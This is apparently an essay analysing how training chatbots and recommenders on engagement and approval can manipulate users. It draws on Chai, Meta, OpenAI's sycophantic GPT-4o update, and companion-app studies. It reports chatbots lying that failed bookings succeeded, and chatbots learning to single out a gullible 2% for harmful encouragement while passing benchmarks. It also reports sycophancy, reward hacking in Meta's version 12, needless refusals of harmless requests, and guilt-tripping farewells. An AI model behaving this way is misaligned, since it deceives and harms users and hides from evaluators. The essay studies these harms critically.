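A proper test would randomly assign new users to a next-step or a long-horizon ranker for several months, then show both groups the same unranked selection of posts. Tampering would be the most likely explanation if the long-horizon group's tastes had shifted towards whatever was most profitable, and if the ranker had shifted them by showing posts that reduced engagement early on. Lower early engagement alone would be weak evidence, since rankers also show people posts they seem unlikely to enjoy in order to learn their tastes.

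### Tampering, teaching and wireheading

A good teacher could count as a tamperer under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition. Suppose a chess app shows a beginner a dull video on endgames because people who watch it enjoy harder games later. The app exploits the link between its recommendations and her preferences, just as the polarising program did. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob. If he had hated his first run and then come to love running, the numbers could be identical, and most people would be glad that someone had pushed him.

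We therefore can't tell from the numbers whether a preference shift is human wireheading. Under the working definition, that depends on whether the user's new wanting or liking comes with the good that usually accompanies it, and whether a person or a training process selected for that wanting or liking. The chess player's new enjoyment comes with a skill. In ordinary persuasion, a person changes his mind for reasons he can examine and reject. Other tastes change because someone gets older or moves in with a jazz fan, and no product selected for the change. Krueger and colleagues warn against software that tries to prevent such changes, since people should be free to respond to good arguments.

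A product can also wirehead someone without changing her preferences. The countdown of shocking moments worked on an appetite its viewer already had.

Whether the ranker has wireheaded Owen depends on facts that his viewing record doesn't contain. It has if he now checks on celebrity feuds all evening, enjoys few of them and would rather have his old evenings back. If he has instead become knowledgeable about the feuds and happy following them, the ranker has changed his tastes without wireheading him, though he might still object that nobody asked him. His approval of the change would be weak evidence in its favor, because the feed has shaped him, as the chatbot may have shaped Martin.

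## How chatbots are trained on approval and continued use

Unlike a ranker, a chatbot writes its own replies, so training it on users' approval or on whether they keep talking directly shapes what it says. Chai, Meta and OpenAI have each described training chatbots this way, in enough detail to show where the process can introduce flattery.

### From ratings to replies

Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then collect judgments of its replies and train a second program, the reward model, to predict them. Next they adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its replies higher. They then test the result on live users, whose conversations can supply data for another round of training.

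Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot what it thinks of her short story. One possible reply calls the story wonderful, and another says that the first two pages are slow. Raters see both and pick the one they prefer. The reward model gives each reply a score, *r*, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(a rater prefers the praise) = σ(*r*(praise) − *r*(criticism)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

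Training adjusts the reward model to reduce this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 if the two replies have equal scores. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen reply scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. If 55% of raters choose the praise, the average loss is lowest when the praise scores 0.20 points higher, because σ(0.20) is 0.55.

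The next step magnifies that small lead. Developers often train the chatbot to maximise its expected score minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far its replies have drifted from a reference model's. If training fully maximises this quantity, a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring reply over the other by e^(*d*/β). With β at 0.1, the lead of 0.20 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A chatbot that praised Nadia's story half the time before this training would then praise it 88% of the time, although 45% of the raters preferred the criticism.

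The training loss is the same whether raters chose a response that praised a story because they thought the story was good or because they found the praise more pleasant to read.

### Longer conversations at Chai

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that the company judged the chatbots' replies by users' behaviour because paid raters are slow and expensive. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. The last reply in every conversation therefore counted as unengaging, even if it had persuaded a tired user to go to bed.

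The chatbot was GPT-J, a small model by today's standards, which Chai had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. Chai didn't retrain the chatbot on the rewards.

This was enough to make conversations much longer. The paper's abstract gives an increase of up to 70% over the same chatbot without a reward model, but the largest increase in the written results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different version of the chatbot. With the original chatbot and 12 million training examples, the increase was 51%. The preprint also has the letter X in several places where a number should be.

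In a separate test, Chai gave groups of new users chatbots whose reward models predicted different things, and measured how many in each group were still using the app after 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
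| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margin of error on each figure for day 30 is about 4.5 points. Choosing replies that kept people typing lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. Choosing replies that people didn't want to replace raised retention twice as much, though it barely lengthened conversations. This is a little like the user with two selves, whom moreish content eventually drives away. But all three reward models increased retention, so none had reached that point.

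Users could also give replies one to four stars. Reward models trained on these ratings lengthened conversations by only 1% to 10%. The comparison with 51% is rough because the tests took place at different times. Also, 84% of ratings were four stars, which left little to learn from. Still, the replies people rated highly seem to have been fairly different from the ones that kept them typing.

Irvine and colleagues assume that people who enjoy a chatbot will talk to it for longer. That is probably true, but people may also keep typing because the chatbot still hasn't answered their question.

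### Fifteen versions at Meta

Meta has since described a much larger operation in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed these versions between January 2024 and April 2025, with a public launch in July 2024. Its stated goal was to improve the breadth and depth of engagement.

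Breadth is the average share of days in the test week on which a person used the product. Depth is the average amount of use, apparently in messages sent, among people who used it. Suppose one person in a group of four chats every day and sends 90 messages, another chats on one day and sends 10, and the other two never open the app. Breadth is 29% and depth is 50 messages. If the heavy user now sends 110 messages, depth rises by 20%, although no one else's use has changed.

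Meta relied mainly on trained annotators for its reward signal. They compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one, sometimes in logged conversations and sometimes while chatting with a character themselves. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases. Engineers used the pairwise choices to train reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The reward models predicted annotators' preferences only roughly. The latest one agreed with annotators on about 75% of pairs from logged conversations and 65% of pairs from live chats, where guessing would get 50%. On comparisons collected after their training had ended, the earlier models' accuracy was about 55–60% and 50–55%, respectively. Their scores were therefore fairly reliable only for replies like those in their training data, and each round of chatbot training produced slightly different replies. Meta responded by collecting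 new comparisons and retraining the reward models for each round. It also used a drift penalty like the one in Nadia's example, but the reference model was a running average of recent chatbot versions, so it changed along with the chatbot.

The engineers also trained programs to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. They concluded that these predictions were too easy to game to use as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a program trained on thumbs-ups learned to favour flattery. Users also tended to skip over clarifying questions and reward the final answer, so the program learned to prefer giving wordy answers over asking what the user meant.

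Predictions of users' replies and thumbs-ups still helped select training data. Candidate models wrote several responses to a real user's message, and the system ranked them using the reward model and these predictions. The best response became a training example if its score was high enough. Users' behaviour therefore influenced the chatbot, but less directly than it would have as a reward.

Annotators are probably harder to flatter than users, because the conversations they rate are usually not about them. But Meta asked them which reply was more engaging, rather than which would do the user more good.

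The last step was a seven-day test on live users, with about 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the old one. Meta also used such tests to choose training methods, and preferred one reinforcement-learning algorithm to another because the first increased breadth by 1.5%. Although the models were trained on only one reply at a time, choosing methods this way could favour longer-term effects, as it did in Krueger's experiments.

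### Version 12 and version 11

Before each test, Meta calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's. It used two reward models, one trained on internal conversations and the other on conversations with users. The table compares the win rates for five versions with their results on live users.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Breadth | Depth |
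|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic, but its users messaged it slightly less than users of the previous version did. This was ordinary reward hacking, since training had produced replies that the reward model overrated. Meta noticed because its own metric did not rise. In terms of the four gaps, version 12 fell short of what the developer wanted, regardless of its effect on users.

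Nie and colleagues concluded that win rates should stay below 65%. Their figures support this only weakly, since versions 11 and 14 both exceeded the limit and did well. They write that versions 13 to 15 kept to it, but their table lists version 14 at 68.1%. The low win rate on internal traffic looks like a better warning sign, though any rule based on so few versions is partly a guess.

Version 11 did what Meta wanted, but the 18.2% gain in depth doesn't show whether it also did what its users would want on reflection. Depth would rise whether a character became funnier or became better at flattering lonely people.

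Some of Meta's improvements were probably good for users. Between versions 9 and 10, refusals of harmless requests on user traffic fell from 49% to 31%. People will write more when their characters stop refusing to talk to them, and few would regret it. But refusals fell only to 28% in version 11, so most of that version's gain must have another cause.

The paper introduces the product as centred on entertainment, social connections and well-being, but it reports no measure of users' well-being. The closest measure is the share of replies with a positive tone, which rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, but a reply can be cheerful whether the user is happy or miserable. The main measures of the replies also leave out sycophancy, so there is no way to tell how much of the extra warmth was deserved.

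Under the working definition, Meta's system clearly meets the selection condition, because the company trained and chose its models for engagement. More messages are some evidence that people wanted to continue, but there is no evidence about whether they got the good that should come with that wanting. A week is also a short time to look for it, since people may enjoy new characters for a week but be tired of them after a month.

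### Harm aimed at the users who reward it

Meta kept users' approval out of its direct rewards. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what could happen if a company included it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from other language models playing the users. After each round, the training made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely.

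In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating if the chatbot admits it. After training, the chatbot often lied and said the booking had succeeded. Other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip or acted as if it had not yet tried to book.

Another setting imitated therapy. Users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for supporting them. The chatbot learned to encourage them. In a third setting, users asked about politics, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view their questions implied. In a fourth, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. These habits appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Similar habits appeared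 in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, it is unrealistic for every user to reward bad advice, so the researchers reduced the share who did and had the rest prefer honest advice. The chatbot saw a short description of each user, and the descriptions of those who rewarded encouragement implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to identify and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. The result held even when the descriptions didn't say these users were gullible, as long as some other cue set them apart.

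An example with invented numbers shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of honest advice and 5% approve of encouragement, while 20% of susceptible users approve of honest advice and 90% approve of encouragement.

| How the chatbot behaves | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
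| Encourages everyone | 5% | 90% | 6.7% |
| Encourages only the 2% | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Encouraging every user would sharply lower the chatbot's ratings, but if it encouraged only the susceptible ones, the company would see average approval rise by 1.4 points. If the company read 100 conversations chosen at random, about two would contain the harmful advice.

Standard tests were little better at detecting the behaviour. After the therapy training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored about the same as the original model on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. We should expect this if the behaviour depends on cues the benchmarks don't contain.

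To prevent the harm, Williams and colleagues then mixed in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, but this hardly reduced the harmful advice in the therapy setting. It did improve the benchmark scores, which made the chatbot look safer than it was. They also had the language model GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking setting, where the chatbot stopped falsely claiming success and learned to steer people away from booking, which the filter was worse at spotting.

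When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They found this striking because training had not included any such reasoning. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is poor evidence that the model was deliberately manipulating anyone.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can teach a chatbot to identify and exploit a susceptible minority if one exists. It doesn't show how common such people are or how clearly their messages would identify them, because the researchers wrote the susceptible users into the simulation. They describe the feedback in the setting with undecided users as unrealistic. They argue, convincingly, that some real people reward bad advice, but a thumbs-up also depends on mood, habit and whether the user notices the button. The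 conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Longer ones might give a chatbot more chances to manipulate people, or make the manipulation easier for people to notice.

Falsely telling a user that a flight has been booked fairly clearly resembles human wireheading. The user is pleased about a flight that doesn't exist, and training selected the lie because it pleased people. Talking someone out of a trip is different, because it avoids a bad rating without giving the user much pleasure. Both behaviors are closely related to sycophancy, and both come from treating the user's approval as the goal.

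Paid annotators give a model less to exploit, because it usually has no information about who will judge its reply. Williams and colleagues note that this doesn't hold for annotators who talk to the model themselves, as some of Meta's did. Even so, an annotator at work is unlikely to reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure with real users is the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

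According to OpenAI, the model not only flattered people but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, as OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes, so even rare bad replies would have reached many people.

OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

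This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply to Nadia at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.2 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.7 and the ratings 0.3, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.69. If the weight of the ratings rises to 0.4 and that of the main signal falls to 0.6, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Most replies might hardly change, but the training would now favor flattery whenever honesty was unwelcome.

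OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new model. The company's published guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results instead and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

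Version 12 had the opposite problem. Meta's live test showed that it scored well with the reward model but didn't please users, whereas the model that passed OpenAI's live test pleased users too much. Testing with more users or measuring the same ratings more precisely would only have made OpenAI more confident.

Press reports suggest that repeated use mattered as well as ratings. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, says that one candidate for the update, known internally as HH, won its trials because people came back more often, although the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. It also says that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success. OpenAI's own account mentions "usage patterns" as something it looks at in trials,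 but doesn't say how much they counted.

The problem probably began before the April update. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (The Star, 2025), a reprint of the New York Times report, says that Sam Altman and other executives were already receiving strange emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. If the problem did predate the update, restoring an earlier version removed the worst of the flattery but perhaps not all of it.

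Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI began training on users' preferences earlier. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that GPT-4o learned from comparisons that ChatGPT showed its users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on such signals improved little on the company's tests of science and reasoning. People may have preferred them for good reasons that those tests did not measure, such as clearer explanations, but a preference for agreeable replies would produce the same pattern.

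### How much of sycophancy comes from training

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company offered it as an early assessment and published no measurements. The update changed several things at once, and OpenAI also suspected that memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT recall earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases. To isolate the effect of the ratings, the company would have to train the same model with and without them and compare how often each version praised bad work.

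Meta's engineers, working with different models and different users, found that predictions of thumbs-ups favoured flattery, which supports the explanation. The simulated chatbots support it too, though their users were designed to reward agreement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a definition of sycophancy as a form of reward hacking in which models tailor their replies "to exploit quirks in the human evaluators".

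Ratings may strengthen sycophancy that a model already has. In the political setting of the 2024 experiment, the chatbot was fairly sycophantic before any training on simulated users. Williams and colleagues say it remains unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the text that models first learn from. That text contains a lot of polite agreement.

A model can also pick up a habit from the conversation it is in. Meta's engineers removed all emojis from the reward model's input, so using them could not earn a higher score, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They attributed the rise to earlier messages in the conversations, whose style the chatbot copied. Flattery could spread in the same way without being rewarded, though the emoji result is only an analogy.

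Sycophancy isn't inevitable, and the models described here date from 2025 or earlier. After the April episode, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before launches and block releases over bad behaviour even when users' ratings were good. Its first statement blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery. Nadia, for example, would stop approving of a chatbot if its praise led to embarrassment in front of a publisher a month later. But a chatbot trained on long-term satisfaction can also score well by changing the user, as the simulated recommenders did. If Nadia comes to expect praise and stops showing her stories to anyone who might criticise them, she could remain very satisfied with the chatbot.

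## What chatbots built for attachment do to their users

A chatbot can make someone feel that they have company, which is normally a sign of having a friend who will still be there next month. If companion chatbots wirehead people, users should grow more attached to them without enjoying them any more or benefiting much. Researchers have started to test this by giving people different kinds of chatbot and following the users for several weeks.

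### Setting the dose of friendliness

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with 3,534 British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later. A third of those in the main trial had already used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

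The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers varied how "relationship-seeking" it was. A warm version joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in the user, while a cool version was formal and businesslike.

They could have set the warmth with written instructions, but a user can talk a chatbot out of those. They used a steering vector instead, which is a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. As Llama processes text, each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, A, and passes it to the next layer. At layer 31, the researchers replaced A with:

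A + λv

Here v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. Each participant got a chatbot with a dose of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 leaves Llama unchanged.

To find v, the researchers used thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one cool, to the same message. They adjusted v to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(dβ[log R(warm) − log R(cool)])

R is the factor by which adding dv changes the probability of a reply, and σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula. β is 0.1, and d is set at random to +1 or −1 so that adding v makes the model warmer and subtracting it makes the model cooler. The loss is 0.69 with no vector and falls to 0.63 if adding v doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cool one.

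Steering kept the chatbot's warmth stable when simulated users asked it halfway through a conversation to act like a close friend or more like a tool. Its warmth changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about 4 points for models that relied on written instructions.

The vector that changed the model's warmth also changed its sycophancy. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but people with a warm chatbot probably also had one that agreed with them more, and the results can't separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement.

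### Four weeks with a warm or a cool chatbot

After each conversation, people rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. Once a week, they said how much they agreed with statements such as "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which the researchers used to measure separation distress.

| Measure (0 to 100) | Average, warm minus cool | How the gap changed over the month |
|---|---|---|
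| Engaging | +7.4 | Shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Shrank |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Grew slightly |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

Slightly more than half of the narrowing in the engagingness gap came from people getting used to the cool chatbots and liking them better. Ratings of the cool versions rose by 0.19 points per session, while ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month.

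Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week on average across all versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose their daily conversations and the £12 an hour the study paid. Both groups faced the same loss of income. The greater interest in future companionship appeared only after repeated use. A single conversation with a warm chatbot made no clear difference a month later.

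People found a warmth dose of 0.5 the most engaging, and it also produced the most attachment and the most interest in future AI companionship. A dose of 1 put some of them off. A company that tuned its chatbot's warmth for the best ratings would therefore end up at roughly the dose that makes users most attached, even if it never measured attachment. Many companies may already be close to that dose. The researchers had GPT-4.1 score the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median model from 2025 was about as warm as Llama at a dose of 0.28.

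The researchers found no sign that any of this improved people's emotional or social health. They gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social ties before and after the four weeks. The warm and cool groups differed by 0.00 SD in emotional health and 0.04 SD in social health, and neither difference was statistically significant. The emotional health estimate has a margin of error of about 0.05 SD, so any effect is probably smaller than the 0.06 SD that people gained by leaving Facebook. Warm chatbots lifted people's mood about 2.5 points more than cool ones immediately after a conversation, but that benefit faded over the weeks.

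The topic of conversation also mattered a little. A random half of the participants discussed personal and emotional matters, and the rest debated British government policy. The emotional group came to rely on the chatbot more but finished with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD). Compared with people who had only one session, the policy debaters seem to have improved while the emotional group stayed the same. This suggests that talking about feelings took up time they could have spent on something better, though the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random.

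### How far this is wanting without liking

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results as a separation of wanting from liking, like that in the rats that hovered over the electrified rod, but their evidence supports something milder. Even in the last session, people found the warm chatbots 4 points more engaging than the cool ones. They liked the warm chatbots slightly less than at first and were sadder to lose them, but people could feel the same way at the end of a pleasant holiday.

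The measure of wanting is also indirect. The researchers fixed the number of sessions, so nobody could use the chatbot more than they meant to. They asked about sadness and future intentions, but people can be sad to lose something without feeling an urge to use it during the day. A questionnaire might also miss some wanting, since opioid users in the earlier button-pressing experiments worked for a dose they believed was worthless.

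One test did involve behaviour. At the end, the researchers told participants that they were about to shut down the servers, and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than those who didn't.

However, goodbyes did not become steadily more common as the chatbots got warmer. They were most common with moderately warm chatbots but also fairly common with the coolest one, so the warm and cool groups did not clearly differ overall. At the coolest setting, 16% of people felt more negative towards the AI after saying goodbye, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. Perhaps some of them had hoped for a kinder ending. People can also say goodbye just to be polite. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session,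 which suggests attachment, but this again compares people in separate trials.

The researchers also classed 23% of individual participants as showing signs of dependency, because their separation distress rose while their liking fell. Liking fell for 41% of all participants and distress rose for 68%, so if the two changes were unrelated, 28% would show both. The combination was rarer than chance would produce because liking and distress mostly moved in the same direction. The classification also ignored the size of each change, so a tiny fall in liking counted as much as a steep one.

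The random assignment gives better evidence. For every 23 people assigned a warm chatbot instead of a cool one, about one more showed this pattern. Discussing emotional topics with a warm chatbot, the combination closest to a real companion app, led to about one more case for every 11 people than debating policy with a cool one.

All these results come from conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. Martin's four hours an evening are at least 24 times as long, and these trials can't show whether the effects grow, level off or reverse with time. In the exit survey, 93% of people said they had enjoyed the study, but the researchers didn't ask whether, on reflection, they were glad of their attachment. The working definition of human wireheading depends on the answer to that question.

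### Chatbots that won't say goodbye

A company can also keep people talking without making the conversation more pleasant. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They first checked how often users say goodbye. In three sets of conversations, 11% to 23% included a farewell, and the share could exceed half in long conversations.

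They then audited six popular apps. They used GPT-4o to simulate a user who exchanged four messages with the companion and then said they were leaving. Two of the researchers read the replies, 200 from each app, and marked those that used emotional pressure to prolong the chat.

Across five of the six apps tested, 37% of 1,000 replies to scripted farewells were manipulative. The rates were 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes well-being, produced no such replies, and including it lowers the overall rate to 31%. The researchers report the 37% as a share of 1,200 "real farewells", but that total includes Flourish, and the farewells came from a script.

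Chai's low rate is a little surprising, since the company had described choosing replies that kept people typing. The audit can't show why the rates differ. A company may have instructed its chatbots to keep users from leaving, training may have favoured replies that did this, or the chatbot may have been playing a clingy character. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and some of these may be possessive because people enjoy that kind of story.

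The researchers tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 Americans chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five messages taken from the audit. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange with an imaginary company's app and said how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the two experiments, although the ordinary goodbye was more neutral in the second.

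| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further time | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Jessie has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Jessie grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Jessie complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
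| Jessie exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement. The averages for messages sent suggest a nearly 16-fold increase, but the ratio is that large only because people who got an ordinary goodbye sent almost no messages. When Jessie promised one more thing, people sent about three more messages and stayed about 80 seconds longer.

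People's reports of how they felt suggest why they stayed. Curiosity explained much of the effect of promising one more thing. Anger explained some of the extra messages after all five tactics but none of the extra time, because people sent a quick reply and left. One person, whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm, wrote, "Are you threatening me?" Guilt explained nothing, perhaps because people felt they owed little to a companion they had known for 15 minutes.

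Enjoyment didn't explain the effect either. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those who received the promise were much more curious than those who got an ordinary goodbye (68 against 52 after a long chat), but expected no more enjoyment from continuing (57 against 58). However, people answered these questions after the conversation, when they already knew whether the one more thing had been worth hearing. Even so, the finding is good evidence that an app can prolong a visit without giving any more pleasure.

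### Whether a plea to stay is wireheading

The working definition includes wanting as well as liking, so a lack of enjoyment doesn't rule out wireheading. Curiosity is a kind of wanting, and someone who stays to hear the one more thing is in much the same position as the viewer of the countdown of shocking moments. If it turns out to be trivial and she wishes she had gone to bed, the first two conditions are met. The third depends on why the app sent the message, which the audit couldn't show.

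But a person who angrily types "let me go" hasn't had their reward response raised, and neither has someone who replies out of politeness. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, about 43% of people answered politely and 75% repeated that they were leaving. An app that counts these replies as engagement benefits from social reward hacking without wireheading the people who send them.

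Being grabbed by the arm or told that Jessie existed only for them made people want to stop using the app. The promise of one more thing held people the longest and did no measurable damage to the imaginary company's reputation. A company that watched for complaints would therefore probably drop the first two tactics and keep the one that held people longest.

### Advice that takes the user's side

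A chatbot that agrees with people can keep them coming back. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026).

Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. On 2,000 posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* recounts one case, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The forum's favourite answer was that the lack of bins means visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

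The *Science* paper reports three experiments with 2,405 people. A preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gives detailed results for two, with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who used the other. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour.

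The effects were larger, at 2 points and 1.5 points, when people read about an imaginary conflict and judged it from the user's side. Press reports said that sycophancy makes people up to 28% less willing to make amends, which matches the result for imaginary conflicts. The reduction was 10% for people's own conflicts.

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. According to The Decoder, it made no difference whether the replies had a neutral, machine-like tone or whether people knew they came from an AI.

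These are statements of intent, collected minutes after a conversation, and nobody checked who later apologised. In the experiment with imaginary conflicts, the non-flattering chatbot told users they were wrong, as the forum had concluded, so some of the difference may come from its criticism instead of the other chatbot's flattery.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that took no side, in five experiments with 3,075 Americans. In the first experiment, participants were asked what they want from a conversation about a personal problem. They wanted practical advice about equally from an AI and from someone close to them, but they wanted understanding and reassurance much more from the person. In the second, the sycophantic chatbot provided more understanding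 and reassurance than the neutral one, but no more practical help.

In the third experiment, people talked through a problem with a chatbot and then imagined discussing it with a particular friend, partner or relative. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 SD), and they felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD).

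The fourth experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. People in three of the groups each had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, depending on their group, and a fourth group had none. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to take a problem to it as to their friends and family. They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

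If friends seem less satisfying because a chatbot is so easy to talk to, the chatbot has made something of real value feel worse by comparison. But the effect on satisfaction with friends is small, and the researchers had registered that measure as exploratory. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group, felt about as well understood by them, and did not differ in emotional well-being. The researchers had also chosen topics where the user was doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, to make harm from flattery as likely as possible.

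In the last experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and picked one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice. So they seem to have wanted comfort, without mistaking it for good advice. If they would still say they wanted it after learning how the chatbot came to agree with them, it is hard to call this wireheading. The people who left Cheng's experiments more certain that they were right are better candidates, because they believed they had received a judgment of their case.

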